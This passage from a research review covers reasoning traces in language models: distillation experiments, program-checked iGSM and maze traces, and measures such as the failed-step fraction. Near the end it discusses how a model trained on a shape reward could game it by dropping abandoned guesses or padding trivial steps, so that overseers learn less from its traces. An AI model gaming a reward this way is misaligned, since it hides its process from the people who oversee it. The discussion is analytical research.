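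A model that only reads a finished trace doesn't have this difficulty. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models still extracted the right answer 83% of the time from traces with all the words removed and the lines shuffled, though they needed the numbers to do so.

A trace can also have its steps in a sensible order without being a real derivation. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares traces written with and without the correct answer in view. On 262 of the harder MATH500 problems, a student trained on traces written without the answer scored 92.6%, compared with 72.5% for one trained on traces written with it. The traces written with the answer in view tended to state it earlier, so a student had less working to learn from.

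The effect of deleting steps from traces depends on the teacher. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected traces from a later version of R1 and from gpt-oss-120b for the same 500,000 or so problems, and kept only those with correct answers. Deleting random steps greatly reduced the performance of students trained on gpt-oss traces, which follow one line of deduction. It barely reduced the performance of students trained on R1 traces, which often jump to another idea without pursuing the last one. Removing the R1 traces with the most frequent branching raised students' scores by an average of 3.6 points. Evidently a teacher can supply too many examples of dead ends and backtracking, which the Berkeley group had suggested students need.

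### Style without the working

The Berkeley run in which two thirds of the steps were missing from the training traces shows most clearly that a student can copy a teacher's style without scoring higher. After training, the student used reasoning keywords 45 times as often and wrote answers nine times as long, but its average score was 53.5%, slightly below the 54.2% it scored before training.

Students trained on shuffled traces copied the style even more heavily. More than 92% of their responses opened with a keyword like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. With every step shuffled, the average number of keywords in an AIME response rose from 143 to 210, while the number of problems solved fell from 12 to 7. Removing all the keywords from the training traces did little harm, so students don't seem to need them.

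In the worst cases, the student never reaches an answer. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Marco-o1 v2*, call this "formalistic long-time thinking". They describe a distilled model asked to translate a one-sentence Chinese greeting. It produced a usable translation, wrote "Wait", tried another, wrote "Alternatively", and continued without giving a final answer.

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, seem at first to show the opposite, that style is enough. They studied 17,000 successful traces and identified four stages (framing the problem, exploring, verifying and combining the results) and the phrases that mark a change of direction, such as "What if" and "Let me double-check". They then prompted GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, to write roughly 18,000 traces using these stages and phrases, and compared students trained on its traces with students trained on R1's.

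| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B, MATH500 (%) | Qwen2.5 32B, MATH500 (%) | Qwen2.5 32B, AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 76.8 | 16.7 |
| R1's traces | 68.4 | 89.0 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o's traces in R1's style | 64.2 | 83.4 | 46.7 |
| The same, altered to end in wrong answers | 48.2 | 80.2 | 26.7 |
| Answers without traces | 40.6 | 78.8 | 20.0 |

The imitation traces worked nearly as well as the real ones. But they contained more than style, because GPT-4o had up to five attempts at each problem and Lippmann and Yang kept only the attempts with correct answers. They say they don't claim that style alone improves reasoning, since the reasoning in even the altered traces is correct until the answer. The Berkeley traces with shuffled or missing steps come closer to testing style alone, and students trained on them gained little or nothing.

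Training on wrong answers also lowered scores more here than in the Berkeley experiment. The smaller student lost 16 points on MATH500, which is large enough that noise is unlikely to explain the drop. Lippmann and Yang deliberately made their traces go wrong at the end, which may have taught students to depart from their own working, whereas QwQ's wrong answers were ordinary mistakes.

### Effort that stops following difficulty

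A longer trace is useful if the problem needs it. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, asked whether students learn when a longer trace is needed as well as what one looks like. They tested 14 models on arithmetic, logic and common-sense problems for which earlier researchers had timed people. The models were R1, DeepSeek-V3, six students of R1, and the six ordinary models those students were made from.

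For each model, the researchers calculated the correlation between the logarithm of its trace length and the logarithm of people's response times. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated. R1's correlation was 0.64. The students averaged 0.34, down from 0.53 before distillation, so their effort matched the difficulty people experienced less closely than before. Yet their accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.0%.

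Hu and colleagues explain this with a "Linear Inflation Law", according to which students multiply their old output length by about 2.44 however hard the problem is. This can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying every length by the same number adds a constant to every logarithm, which leaves the correlation unchanged. Since the correlation fell, students must have lengthened some traces much more than others. The 2.44 figure comes from comparing whole models by their average length divided by accuracy, so it describes averages rather than individual problems.

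They also argue that reinforcement learning teaches a model how much effort to put into a problem, and that imitation doesn't. Their comparison only loosely supports this, because R1's training included two rounds of imitation. Researchers also still dispute whether trace length measures effort, or whether much of a trace plays no part in reaching the answer.

### When better-looking traces teach less

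Developers often choose training traces that score well with a reward model, a learned grader that may favour a polished style. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, found that this can backfire with small students. Their main student, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, first solved about 34,000 problems by itself. They then trained it on different solutions to the same problems: its own, repaired versions of its own, solutions from an existing dataset, and solutions that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch.

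| Training solutions | Reward-model score | Student's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-5.2 | 1.88 | 30.0 |
| Student's own, repaired by GPT-5.2 in the student's style | 1.81 | 38.2 |
| From an existing dataset | 1.78 | 31.3 |
| Student's own, repaired by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 34.1 |
| Student's own | 1.47 | 37.1 |
| Student's own, repaired by a larger Qwen model in the student's style | 1.37 | 39.1 |

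The solutions with the highest score produced the worst student, and those with the lowest score produced the best. Qian and colleagues think unfamiliar style caused this. GPT-5.2 replaced the student's loose wording with dense notation, which was harder for the student to predict. Correcting the logic but keeping the student's style removed the problem, even when GPT-5.2 made the corrections and the reward score stayed high. So a high score isn't harmful in itself, but it doesn't measure whether a particular student can learn from the text.

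The result depends partly on the training method. The accuracies above come from a variant of fine-tuning that gives less weight to tokens to which the student assigns low probability, which may favour familiar text. With ordinary fine-tuning, training on GPT-5.2's solutions gave slightly higher accuracy than training on the student's own (23.3% versus 22.7%).

Students don't always learn more from traces they find easier to predict. Li, Xi and colleagues found that students learned more from gpt-oss's traces than from R1's, even though gpt-oss's were harder for them to predict. Their students were larger, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and trained on far more examples. Qian and colleagues limit their own claim to small models and mathematics.

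### Drawing out ability that is already there

Despite these problems, distillation can produce students that score too high to have copied only the look of reasoning. The best student in the study by Li, Xi and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on gpt-oss's traces, averaged 82.0% on the 2024 AIME over 32 runs. DeepSeek reported 79.8% for the original R1, which is about twenty times as large.

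Much of the ability seems to come from the student. The Berkeley group gave students without fine-tuning several attempts at each OlympiadBench problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Fine-tuned students did about as well in one attempt as these students did in 2 to 16, so fine-tuning mostly helped students find on the first try what they could already find occasionally. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved less than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, gained little from fine-tuning.

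Two other results fit this explanation. GPT-4o scored only 16.7% on the 2024 AIME with Lippmann and Yang's reasoning-style prompt, while the 32-billion-parameter student trained on its traces scored 46.7%, so the student can't have copied that skill from its teacher. Yu, Liang and colleagues trained students only on problems the students could already solve at least seven times out of eight, and the students still got better at other problems.

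Distillation may still add ability. A Llama-3.1-8B student trained on about 500,000 gpt-oss traces reached 53.8% on the 2024 AIME, which is hard to reconcile with the small gain at Berkeley unless a large training set can teach something new. All these students had also been pretrained on vast amounts of text, including mathematics. To see what traces contribute without that background, researchers have to train models from scratch, as in the grade-school experiments of *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), some of which use traces with their meaning removed.

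A student model can copy a teacher's form without having the teacher's ability. Researchers knew this before reasoning models existed to distil. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's conversations, and crowdworkers rated about 70% of the outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and the fine-tuned model up to 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

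A 13-billion-parameter imitator's score on factual questions fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Training on 6,000 factual questions and answers raised the imitator's score to 27, so imitation could improve accuracy when the examples targeted it. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later reached a similar conclusion about small models that imitate mathematical solutions. They attributed most of the models' gains to matching the expected format.

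Copying the form of good reasoning can therefore bring out ability that a student already had, but the copied form is not evidence of that ability. The crowdworkers who mistook confident, well-organised answers for accurate ones could not have told the difference without checking the facts.

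## Grade-school problems with program-checked traces: right answers, invalid steps

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), Ratish Puduppully and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems. The traces were in a fixed format that a program can check step by step, unlike the ordinary prose traces in the distillation experiments, which no program can check that way.

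### Problems built from a known graph

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, introduced the problems, which they call iGSM. A generator draws a random graph of quantities, with arrows showing which ones depend on which, and then describes the graph in English. Here is an example from Puduppully and colleagues, reworded because the generator's English is clumsy:

"A manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut). There are 3 more manatees in a salt marsh than ilea in a manatee. A manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. An estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs are there in a salt marsh?"

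All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. For example, 21 + 18 is 39, which becomes 16. This keeps the numbers small, so that models rarely fail because of a hard sum. The correct trace has five steps:

| Quantity | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | w = 18 |
| Manatees per marsh | A = 3 + w = 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Q = A = 21 |
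| Organs per manatee | m = Q + w = 21 + 18 = 16 |
| Organs per marsh | z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 14 |

The last two quantities are not in the problem, so solving it requires knowing that ilea and salivary glands are organs. It also requires ignoring the walruses. Each step takes one operation, and a problem's difficulty is the number of operations it needs.

The checking program tests whether each step uses only letters that the trace has already defined, takes exactly the inputs that the graph prescribes, and has correct arithmetic. It also tests whether the trace ends with the quantity in the question. It compares the answer with the key separately.

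If a model wrote 21 × 16 = 15 in the last step, the step would fail the arithmetic check. If it instead wrote m = A + w for the organs per manatee, it would be adding the manatees in a marsh to the ilea in a manatee, which is meaningless. But A and Q are both 21, so the sum would still be 16 and the answer would still be 14. Only the check on inputs catches this error, and that check requires the problem as well as the trace.

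The program doesn't check how a step combines its inputs. In one trace that passed, the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones in a lizard and the number of lizards by the bones in a crocodile, and got 22 instead of 20. "Valid" therefore has a slightly looser meaning here than in the report's other examples. Of 4,096 problems with 20 operations, 132 had a wrong answer and a trace that passed, nearly all because of mix-ups like this.

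Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, objects that iGSM problems are gibberish, that their sentences are all alike, and that in their arithmetic 7 children who each have 20 cookies have 2 cookies in total. These are good reasons not to treat an iGSM score as a measure of skill at real word problems. But the uniformity also allows a program to check every step.

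### Validity falls as problems get harder

Puduppully and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model, built like OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2, on problems with up to 15 operations. Every training trace was valid and had no unnecessary steps. They tested the model on 4,096 new problems at each of several difficulty levels, some harder than anything in training.

| Operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
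| Right answers | 4,047 (98.8%) | 3,410 (83.3%) | 2,376 (58.0%) |
| Right answers with an invalid trace | 20 (0.5%) | 256 (7.5%) | 750 (31.6%) |
| Invalid traces that pass every check needing only the trace | 19 (95.0%) | 200 (78.1%) | 384 (51.2%) |

Almost all right answers had valid traces on problems at the edge of the training range, but almost a third had invalid traces on problems with 23 operations. The model had seen only valid traces in training and no grader had rewarded its outputs, so nothing in training had encouraged invalid traces.

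The percentages in the last row fall because more of the traces break down visibly on harder problems. At 23 operations, 352 of the 750 invalid traces could not be parsed, for example because they used a letter without defining it. But errors that are invisible in the trace also became more common, rising from 0.5% of all right answers at 15 operations to 5.9% at 20 and 16.2% at 23. The program classed none of the failures as arithmetic errors, so the calculator that catches the 3,500 mg sum in the paracetamol example would not have helped here.

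Doubling the number of training steps only slightly raised the share of right answers with valid traces, from 68% to 71% on problems with 23 operations. A model from a second run of the original training recipe answered only 47.3% of these problems correctly, but 68% of its right answers again had valid traces.

The 31.6% figure still depends on the model. In the conference version of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that their model solved 76.8% of 23-operation problems with every step correct. The comparable figure for Puduppully's model is 39.7%. Even if Ye's model had guessed the right answer to every remaining problem, only 23.2% of its right answers would have had invalid traces.

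### How a right answer survives a wrong step

At 23 operations, 377 right answers came with a trace whose only fault was a step with the wrong inputs. Puduppully and colleagues worked out why the answer was right anyway:

- In 234 traces, the wrong input gave the right value, as when A stands in for Q.
- In 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero.
- In 20, the wrong value fed into the answer, which came out right regardless.
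- In 4, the model never used the wrong value again.

One of the 20 shows how an error can cancel out. The model calculated a quantity as 15 when it should have been 6. The problem defined a second quantity as 5 more than the first and asked for 9 times the difference between them. That difference is 5 whatever the first quantity is, so the answer was still right.

Zeros are common in iGSM because any total that the problem doesn't mention counts as zero, and multiplying by zero gives zero. A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%. With so many zeros and only 23 possible values, wrong steps are more likely to lead to the right answer by coincidence than in ordinary arithmetic. The same model might reach fewer right answers through wrong steps on more natural problems.

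### Training on traces that make no sense

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces, leaving the problems and answers unchanged. These models learned mathematics only from this training, whereas the student model in the Berkeley experiment was already capable.

For the shuffled sets, a program took the first 10% or 30% of each trace's sentences and put all their tokens in random order. The program rounded up to whole sentences, so it scrambled about 21% and 29% of the tokens in the traces. For the swapped set, it paired each problem with the trace from an unrelated problem. Another model learned to answer with no trace.

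| Training traces | Up to 15 operations (%) | 15 (%) | 20 (%) | 23 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The models trained on shuffled or swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. Within the training range, the model trained on swapped traces still got 81.7% of answers right, but the model without traces got 87.6%, so the swapped traces didn't help and probably did harm. On problems with ten operations, the swapped-trace model scored 36.6%, compared with 58.2% for the model without traces. Both solved practically every problem with up to four operations, which a network of this size can evidently do without written steps. Beyond the training range, both did little better than always answering 0.

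The shuffled traces did help. At 20 operations, the model trained on 30% shuffled traces scored 43.5%, compared with 18.0% without traces, and a second training run gave 38.1%. Its traces open with a jumble of words and numbers, then continue in normal sentences that use values from the jumble. In one example, the model picked out 13 and 22, the correct values of two quantities it needed. In another, it picked out a 5 where it needed a 19, and its answer was wrong although every later sum was right.

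A trace can therefore hold results the model needs in a form no reader could follow. But when three quarters or more of the sentences were shuffled, models usually failed to finish their traces on problems beyond the training range.

### Why swapped traces worked in mazes

An earlier experiment seemed to show that swapped traces are as good as real ones. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues at Arizona State University trained models with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Two of the researchers later took part in the iGSM study.

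The training traces were records of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always picks the cell n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of moves from the start to n, and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance from n to the goal, ignoring walls. The trace records each cell that the algorithm adds to the list or finishes with, along with both numbers. A checking program can replay the trace and reject it if, say, a step enters a wall or finishes with a cell that was never on the list.

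Valid traces became less common on harder mazes, as they later did on harder iGSM problems. A model trained on searches of limited length found a correct path in 67.8% of new mazes with searches in the same length range, and 87.9% of those paths came with a valid trace. For mazes with the longest searches, the figures fell to 16.2% and 51.8%.

The effect of swapping was very different, however:

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Real traces (%) | Swapped traces (%) |
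|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | No loops | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| No loops | Caves | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Random walls | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Random walls | Caves | 62.1 | 95.4 |

Models trained on swapped traces did about as well as the others or better, including on unfamiliar types of maze. A model trained without traces on the mazes with no loops solved only 10.0% of them, so easy mazes alone don't explain the results. Accuracy dropped when the researchers swapped only some of the traces, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. They concluded that it matters more for traces to be consistent than correct.

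Puduppully and colleagues suggest an explanation for the difference. An unfamiliar maze has a new layout, but the grid stays the same size. A harder iGSM problem adds calculations that each need the result of an earlier one. When there are too many calculations to do in one pass through the network, the model has to write down intermediate results, and a trace about a different problem gives it nowhere to write them.

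They also cite an experiment in which meaningless filler tokens worked nearly as well as real reasoning on a task whose parts a model can compute in parallel. The swapped maze traces may have acted as filler too, letting the model do more computation. The form of the answer may also matter, since a model can work out part of a path while writing its long list of moves, whereas an iGSM answer is a single number.

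In the maze study, Valmeekam and colleagues also further trained the models that had learned from real traces, using GRPO to reward correct paths. On mazes with random walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Multiplying these figures gives the share of all mazes solved with a valid trace, which fell from 46% to 39%. Wen and colleagues found the opposite trend in mathematics. Presumably some of the model's invalid ways of searching found a path more often than its valid ones, so the reward favoured them. On the mazes without loops, the share of valid traces stayed at about 98%.

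### Short traces as evidence of planning

Two years before Puduppully's study, Ye and colleagues used iGSM to argue that models really learn to reason. Their models solved longer problems than any in training and almost never calculated a quantity that wasn't needed for the answer. The researchers argued that a model can leave out unneeded quantities from the start only if it works out which ones it needs before it begins to write.

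They looked for such a plan with probes, small classifiers that predict a fact from the model's internal state. After the model had read the question but before it had written anything, a probe could tell with an accuracy of about 95% or more whether a given quantity was necessary. Davis, who rejected almost every other claim in the study, accepted that the models write the shortest solutions.

Puduppully and colleagues point out that the training traces never contained unnecessary steps either, so the models may just have copied their brevity. When they trained a model on traces that calculated everything in the problem, only 40% of its traces at 15 operations were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the usual model. This shows that the task alone doesn't make a model brief, but it doesn't explain how the usual model identifies which steps to leave out.

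Their other objection is that every training question asks for the last quantity in the graph, the one that nothing else depends on. A model that just works toward the end of the graph could therefore appear to select what the question needs. To tell these two behaviors apart, they kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. For example, if the manatee problem asked for the number of salivary glands in a manatee, the trace could stop after three steps, and any count of organs would be needed only for the original question.

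Asking a different question raised the share of right answers with unnecessary steps from 0.4% to 3.7% at 20 operations. In a version of iGSM with more irrelevant sentences, the share rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the extra steps belonged to the old question, although only 18% to 28% of the available unnecessary steps did. The model clearly tended to work toward the end of the graph.

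Puduppully and colleagues conclude that the short traces result from how iGSM poses its questions, which seems too strong. A model that always worked toward the end of the graph would have added extra steps on most of the new questions. This model added none on more than 90% of those it got right, so it had mostly adjusted to a kind of question it had never seen.

Ye and colleagues had run the same test and also found a few extra steps. In their main set of problems, before the model began to write, the probe had already wrongly marked between half and two thirds of the extra quantities as necessary. They interpreted these steps as planning mistakes, which also fits the newer results. But a probe shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it to decide what to write.

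### Whether to read traces as thoughts

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, the Arizona State group (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) draws the broader conclusion from its experiments that researchers should stop describing traces as thoughts, or even as reasoning. A person's "aha" may signal a sudden insight, but when a model writes "aha", they argue, the only change is that its input is one word longer.

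They support this with the maze results and several other studies. A model trained on complicated mazes often kept writing until it ran out of space when given an empty grid, so they doubt that a long trace means a hard problem. In another experiment, people who could not check the answers themselves accepted more wrong ones when they also saw the trace or a summary of it.

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest thinking of a trace as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write because it makes a right answer more likely. A trace may have a readable meaning, they argue, but doesn't need one. They make an exception for instructions that a model sends to other software, because that software must be able to interpret them. They conclude that anyone who has to trust an answer should verify the answer itself.

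The iGSM results support only part of this. They confirm that a right answer can follow an invalid trace that looks sound, but they also show that the content of traces matters on hard problems. On problems with 20 operations, the model trained on clean traces scored 83.3% and the one trained on swapped traces scored 16.5%. Puduppully and colleagues say they are not claiming that traces don't matter.

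An invalid trace can also be faithful. If a model adds A to w and writes that down, the trace is an accurate record of a faulty calculation. Testing whether the answer depended on that step requires changing the trace or cutting it short, as the Stanford group did to measure causal importance. The checking program doesn't do this, so it can't show whether the traces record the model's reasoning.

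Verifying the answer is good advice for mazes, where a program can follow the path and check whether it reaches the goal. That advice is harder to apply to the manatee problem, because without an answer key, someone has to redo the calculation or check the steps to know whether 14 is right.

All these models are tiny by current standards, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying their figures to the most capable models. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results with a larger model, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 fine-tuned on mazes, and the Arizona State group has also found right answers after wrong traces in larger models fine-tuned for question answering. But those models also learned to write traces in a form that a program could check, whereas most reasoning models write free prose.

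## The failed-step measure: grading the shape of a trace

Graders can measure the form of a trace even when no program can check its steps. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) compared three measures of form to see which best predicts a right answer. Some earlier researchers had raised accuracy by inserting "wait" when a model was about to stop, which made it write more and recheck its work, while others had found that shorter traces did better.

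Feng and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, studied ten models, including R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gpt-oss-120b. Each model made 16 attempts at each of 300 competition mathematics questions, spread evenly over six difficulty levels, and 198 difficult science questions.

### Turning a trace into a graph

Length is the number of characters in the trace. Review share is the fraction of those characters in passages that check, restate or undo earlier work. To find these passages, the researchers split each trace at phrases such as "Wait" and had a language model label each piece as progress or review. The model's labels matched human labels about 90% of the time.

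The failed-step fraction requires a graph of the trace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode off, drew one node for each step and an arrow from one step to another if the second used the first. It coloured failed attempts pink and all other steps blue. The measure is then

failed-step fraction = (failed steps) / (all steps)

Here is an invented trace for the question "A rectangle has a perimeter of 20 and an area of 22. How long is its diagonal?" The problem statement and the final answer count as steps.

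1. The problem statement.
2. Call the sides a and b. Then a + b = 10 and ab = 22.
3. Maybe they are whole numbers. 2 and 8 give an area of 16.
4. 3 and 7 give 21.
5. 4 and 6 give 24, so whole numbers don't work.
6. Back to the equations. The diagonal squared is a² + b².
7. (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b².
8. So a² + b² = 100 − 44 = 56.
9. √56 = 2√14.
10. The diagonal is 2√14, or about 7.5.

Steps 3 to 5 form an abandoned branch. The arrow to step 6 comes from step 2, because nothing after step 5 uses the guesses. The failed-step fraction is 3/10, or 0.3.

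Every statement in the failed branch is true, since "failed" means only that the model gave up on that approach. Conversely, the model abandons no approach in the paracetamol traces with the 3,500 mg sum and the 5,000 mg maximum, so both get a perfect score of 0. The measure therefore can't replace a check of validity or facts.

### Separating dead ends from difficulty

Hard problems lead to more dead ends and more wrong answers, so the two would be correlated even if dead ends did no harm. Feng and colleagues controlled for this by comparing attempts at the same question. If a model's attempts at a question have an average failed-step fraction of 0.4, an attempt with 0.3 counts as −0.1. They adjusted correctness in the same way and left out questions that a model always or never got right.

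For most models, shorter traces and traces with less review more often ended in correct answers. Claude was an exception in mathematics, where more review was associated with more correct answers. A lower failed-step fraction was associated with correct answers for all ten models, in both mathematics and science. The correlations in mathematics were clearest on the three hardest levels. The timing of the first failed step made little difference.

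This method controls for differences between questions but not between attempts at the same question. If a model misreads a question on one attempt, the misreading may cause both the extra dead ends and the wrong answer.

### Choosing traces and deleting branches

Feng and colleagues used two interventions to test whether failed branches cause wrong answers. First, they had each model write 64 traces per problem and kept the answer from the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction. This raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME by roughly 5% to 13% over a random choice and also helped every model on the science questions. Choosing by length or review share usually helped less.

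They call this causal evidence, but choosing among finished traces doesn't change any of them. The method would work just as well if dead ends were only a symptom of a misunderstanding and didn't cause wrong answers themselves. The result does show that the measure is useful for selecting traces, especially as Claude drew the graphs without seeing the correct answers.

The second intervention changed the traces. The researchers took 80 traces from R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b, all with wrong answers, and cut each one off just after a failed branch. The model then continued the text eight times with the branch kept, eight times with it removed, and eight times with a short summary in its place.

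| Model and branch | Branch kept (% right) | Branch summarised (% right) | Branch deleted (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, first failed branch | 20.9 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| R1, last failed branch | 9.7 | 22.6 | 23.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed branch | 28.1 | 29.5 | 36.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed branch | 16.5 | 25.2 | 27.3 |

Deleting the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed branch biases what the model writes next, even after it has backtracked.

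The choice of traces probably exaggerates this effect. Deleting the branch takes the model back to an earlier point in a failed trace, and in such traces the chance of success tends to fall as the text goes on, whatever the text contains. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success, and its next step is equally likely to raise that to 80% or lower it to 20%. The step does no harm on average. But in 80% of the traces that end in failure, the step lowered the chance to 20%, so the average chance after the step in failed traces is only 32%. Deleting the step would seem to raise the chance of success by 18 points. To rule this out, the researchers would have to delete ordinary steps from the same traces, or failed branches from successful ones.

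### Evidence from puzzles and code

In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined whether the model was right to abandon a branch. They studied Qwen3-8B on logic puzzles, arithmetic puzzles and planning problems, where a program can check whether a branch could still lead to a correct solution. Abandoning a branch that could have worked barely changed the odds of a wrong answer, compared with traces of the same length on the same task (the odds ratio was 1.07, where 1 means no difference). The main drawback was lost time, since the typical detour took up about 21% of the trace. Deriving something that earlier results ruled out raised the odds of a wrong answer much more, with an odds ratio of 2.9.

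Comparing traces of equal length may hide some of the harm, because dead ends make traces longer. Even so, these results suggest that uncaught errors matter more than abandoned attempts. Li, Wang and colleagues also found that half of the steps flagged by words such as "alternatively" left a branch that was already hopeless. The failed-step fraction counts leaving a hopeless branch the same as leaving a branch too early.

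Longer reasoning sometimes correlates with success. Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, gave six models 100 programming tasks. On the 14 hard tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking averaged 13.75 steps when it succeeded and 8.1 when it failed, and the correlation between steps and success was 0.79. For R1 it was −0.58. On the other 86 tasks, the correlations were close to zero.

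This is weak evidence against Feng's results. Gemini solved only four of the hard tasks and R1 only two, and the study compared different tasks rather than repeated attempts at the same one. The models also wrote short numbered lists of steps on request, which are closer to written solutions than to ordinary traces. The two findings are also compatible, because a long list with no abandoned steps has a failed-step fraction of 0.

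Xue and colleagues also changed the number of steps directly. Asking for 10% to 100% more steps rescued some failed attempts, though a few would have been rescued by simply trying again. Larger increases did not reliably help more than smaller ones. Cutting 10% to 30% of the steps often did no harm on ordinary tasks but usually caused failure on hard ones. In one case, the shortened plan omitted the step of reading the input file.

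Length can also predict failure because a model that repeats itself until it reaches its token limit produces a long trace and no answer. In *SEER*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that 86.4% of the programming responses that hit a limit of about 16,000 tokens were stuck in loops.

### Shape as part of a larger grade

A grader can combine shape with checks of the steps and the answer. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, do this in a benchmark of 150 mathematics problems. Each problem comes with a short list of the assertions that a solution needs. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, uses the list to mark each step of a solution valid or invalid, and a formula turns the marks into a score out of 10:

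score = 10 × (valid steps / all steps) − length penalty − early-error penalty

The score can't fall below 0. If r is the relative difference between the number of steps and a reference number, the length penalty is 4r·eʳ, capped at 3. Solutions that are too short get 1.5 times this penalty. The early-error penalty is 5 points if the first invalid step is step 1, shrinks if it comes later, and disappears after step 25. Zheng and colleagues call the score "hazard-aware" because they based this schedule on the hazard rate, the chance that a solution goes wrong at a given step if it has been valid until then. This score makes up 70% of the overall grade, and the answer, which earns 10 if correct and 0 if not, makes up the other 30%.

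Suppose the reference has five steps, and a model writes six, and only the first is invalid. The valid steps contribute 8.33, the length penalty is 0.98 and the early-error penalty is 5, so the score is 2.36. If the answer is right, the overall grade is 4.65. The same solution without the error would get 9.32.

Of 996 solutions with right answers, 66 scored 3 or less, and Zheng and colleagues call these lucky guesses. The example shows that one early slip can put a solution in this group, so some of the 66 may contain mostly sound reasoning. The length penalty also takes 3 points from a fully valid solution that has twice the reference number of steps.

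Adding the two penalties to a simple average of step marks slightly raised the correlation with human scores, from 0.637 to 0.642 for Gemini's marks. The human rubric also deducted points for early errors, which may explain the improvement. The benchmark grades only the numbered steps that a model presents after its thinking, so dead ends in the trace don't affect the score.

### If the failed-step fraction became a reward

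In *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) used the failed-step fraction as a training reward for a model that rewrites traces rather than one that solves problems. The rewriter turns R1's mathematics traces into training material for a smaller student model. A rewrite with any failed step gets no reward. The others get a higher reward if the student model can predict them easily and they lead it toward the same answer as the original trace.

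| Training traces for Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics (%) | Science and general knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 70.0 |
| R1's originals | 51.8 | 56.3 |
| R1's originals, only those without failed steps | 52.7 | 57.6 |
| Those with failed steps rewritten | 54.2 | 71.1 |
| The same, with no failed-step rule in the reward | 52.5 | 66.3 |

Selecting traces without failed steps added only 1.7 points in mathematics and 4.8 on the other tests, so most of the improvement came from rewriting.

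Some of the rewriter's outputs also mentioned "the original reasoning process", which a student should never see. Luo and colleagues added a filter for such phrases, but it mostly checks the first 60 characters. They also tested how well the reward tolerates errors by reversing 20% of the judge's decisions at random, which lowered the mathematics score by only 1.3 points. However, random errors are less dangerous than consistent ones, which a model can learn to exploit.

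We can only infer how rewarding a model for a low failed-step fraction would change its traces. In the rectangle example, the model could lower its score from 0.3 to 0 by leaving out the guesses, or to 0.15 by adding ten trivial steps. It could also stay with a bad approach to the end, since only abandoned steps count as failed. An outcome reward would discourage staying with a bad approach, because that leads to wrong answers, but not leaving out guesses or adding trivial steps. The trace would then look more direct, but an overseer would learn less from it about what the model had tried.

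Experiments with other shape rewards show that they can coexist with better answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, trained Qwen3-4B without checking any answers. Their program groups similar steps and links two groups when a step from one follows a step from the other. The reward is

C/2 + 1/(1 + L)

C measures how often a group's neighbours are linked to each other, and L is the average number of links on the shortest path between two groups. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 64.5% to 72.2%, compared with 71.7% for training on correct answers.

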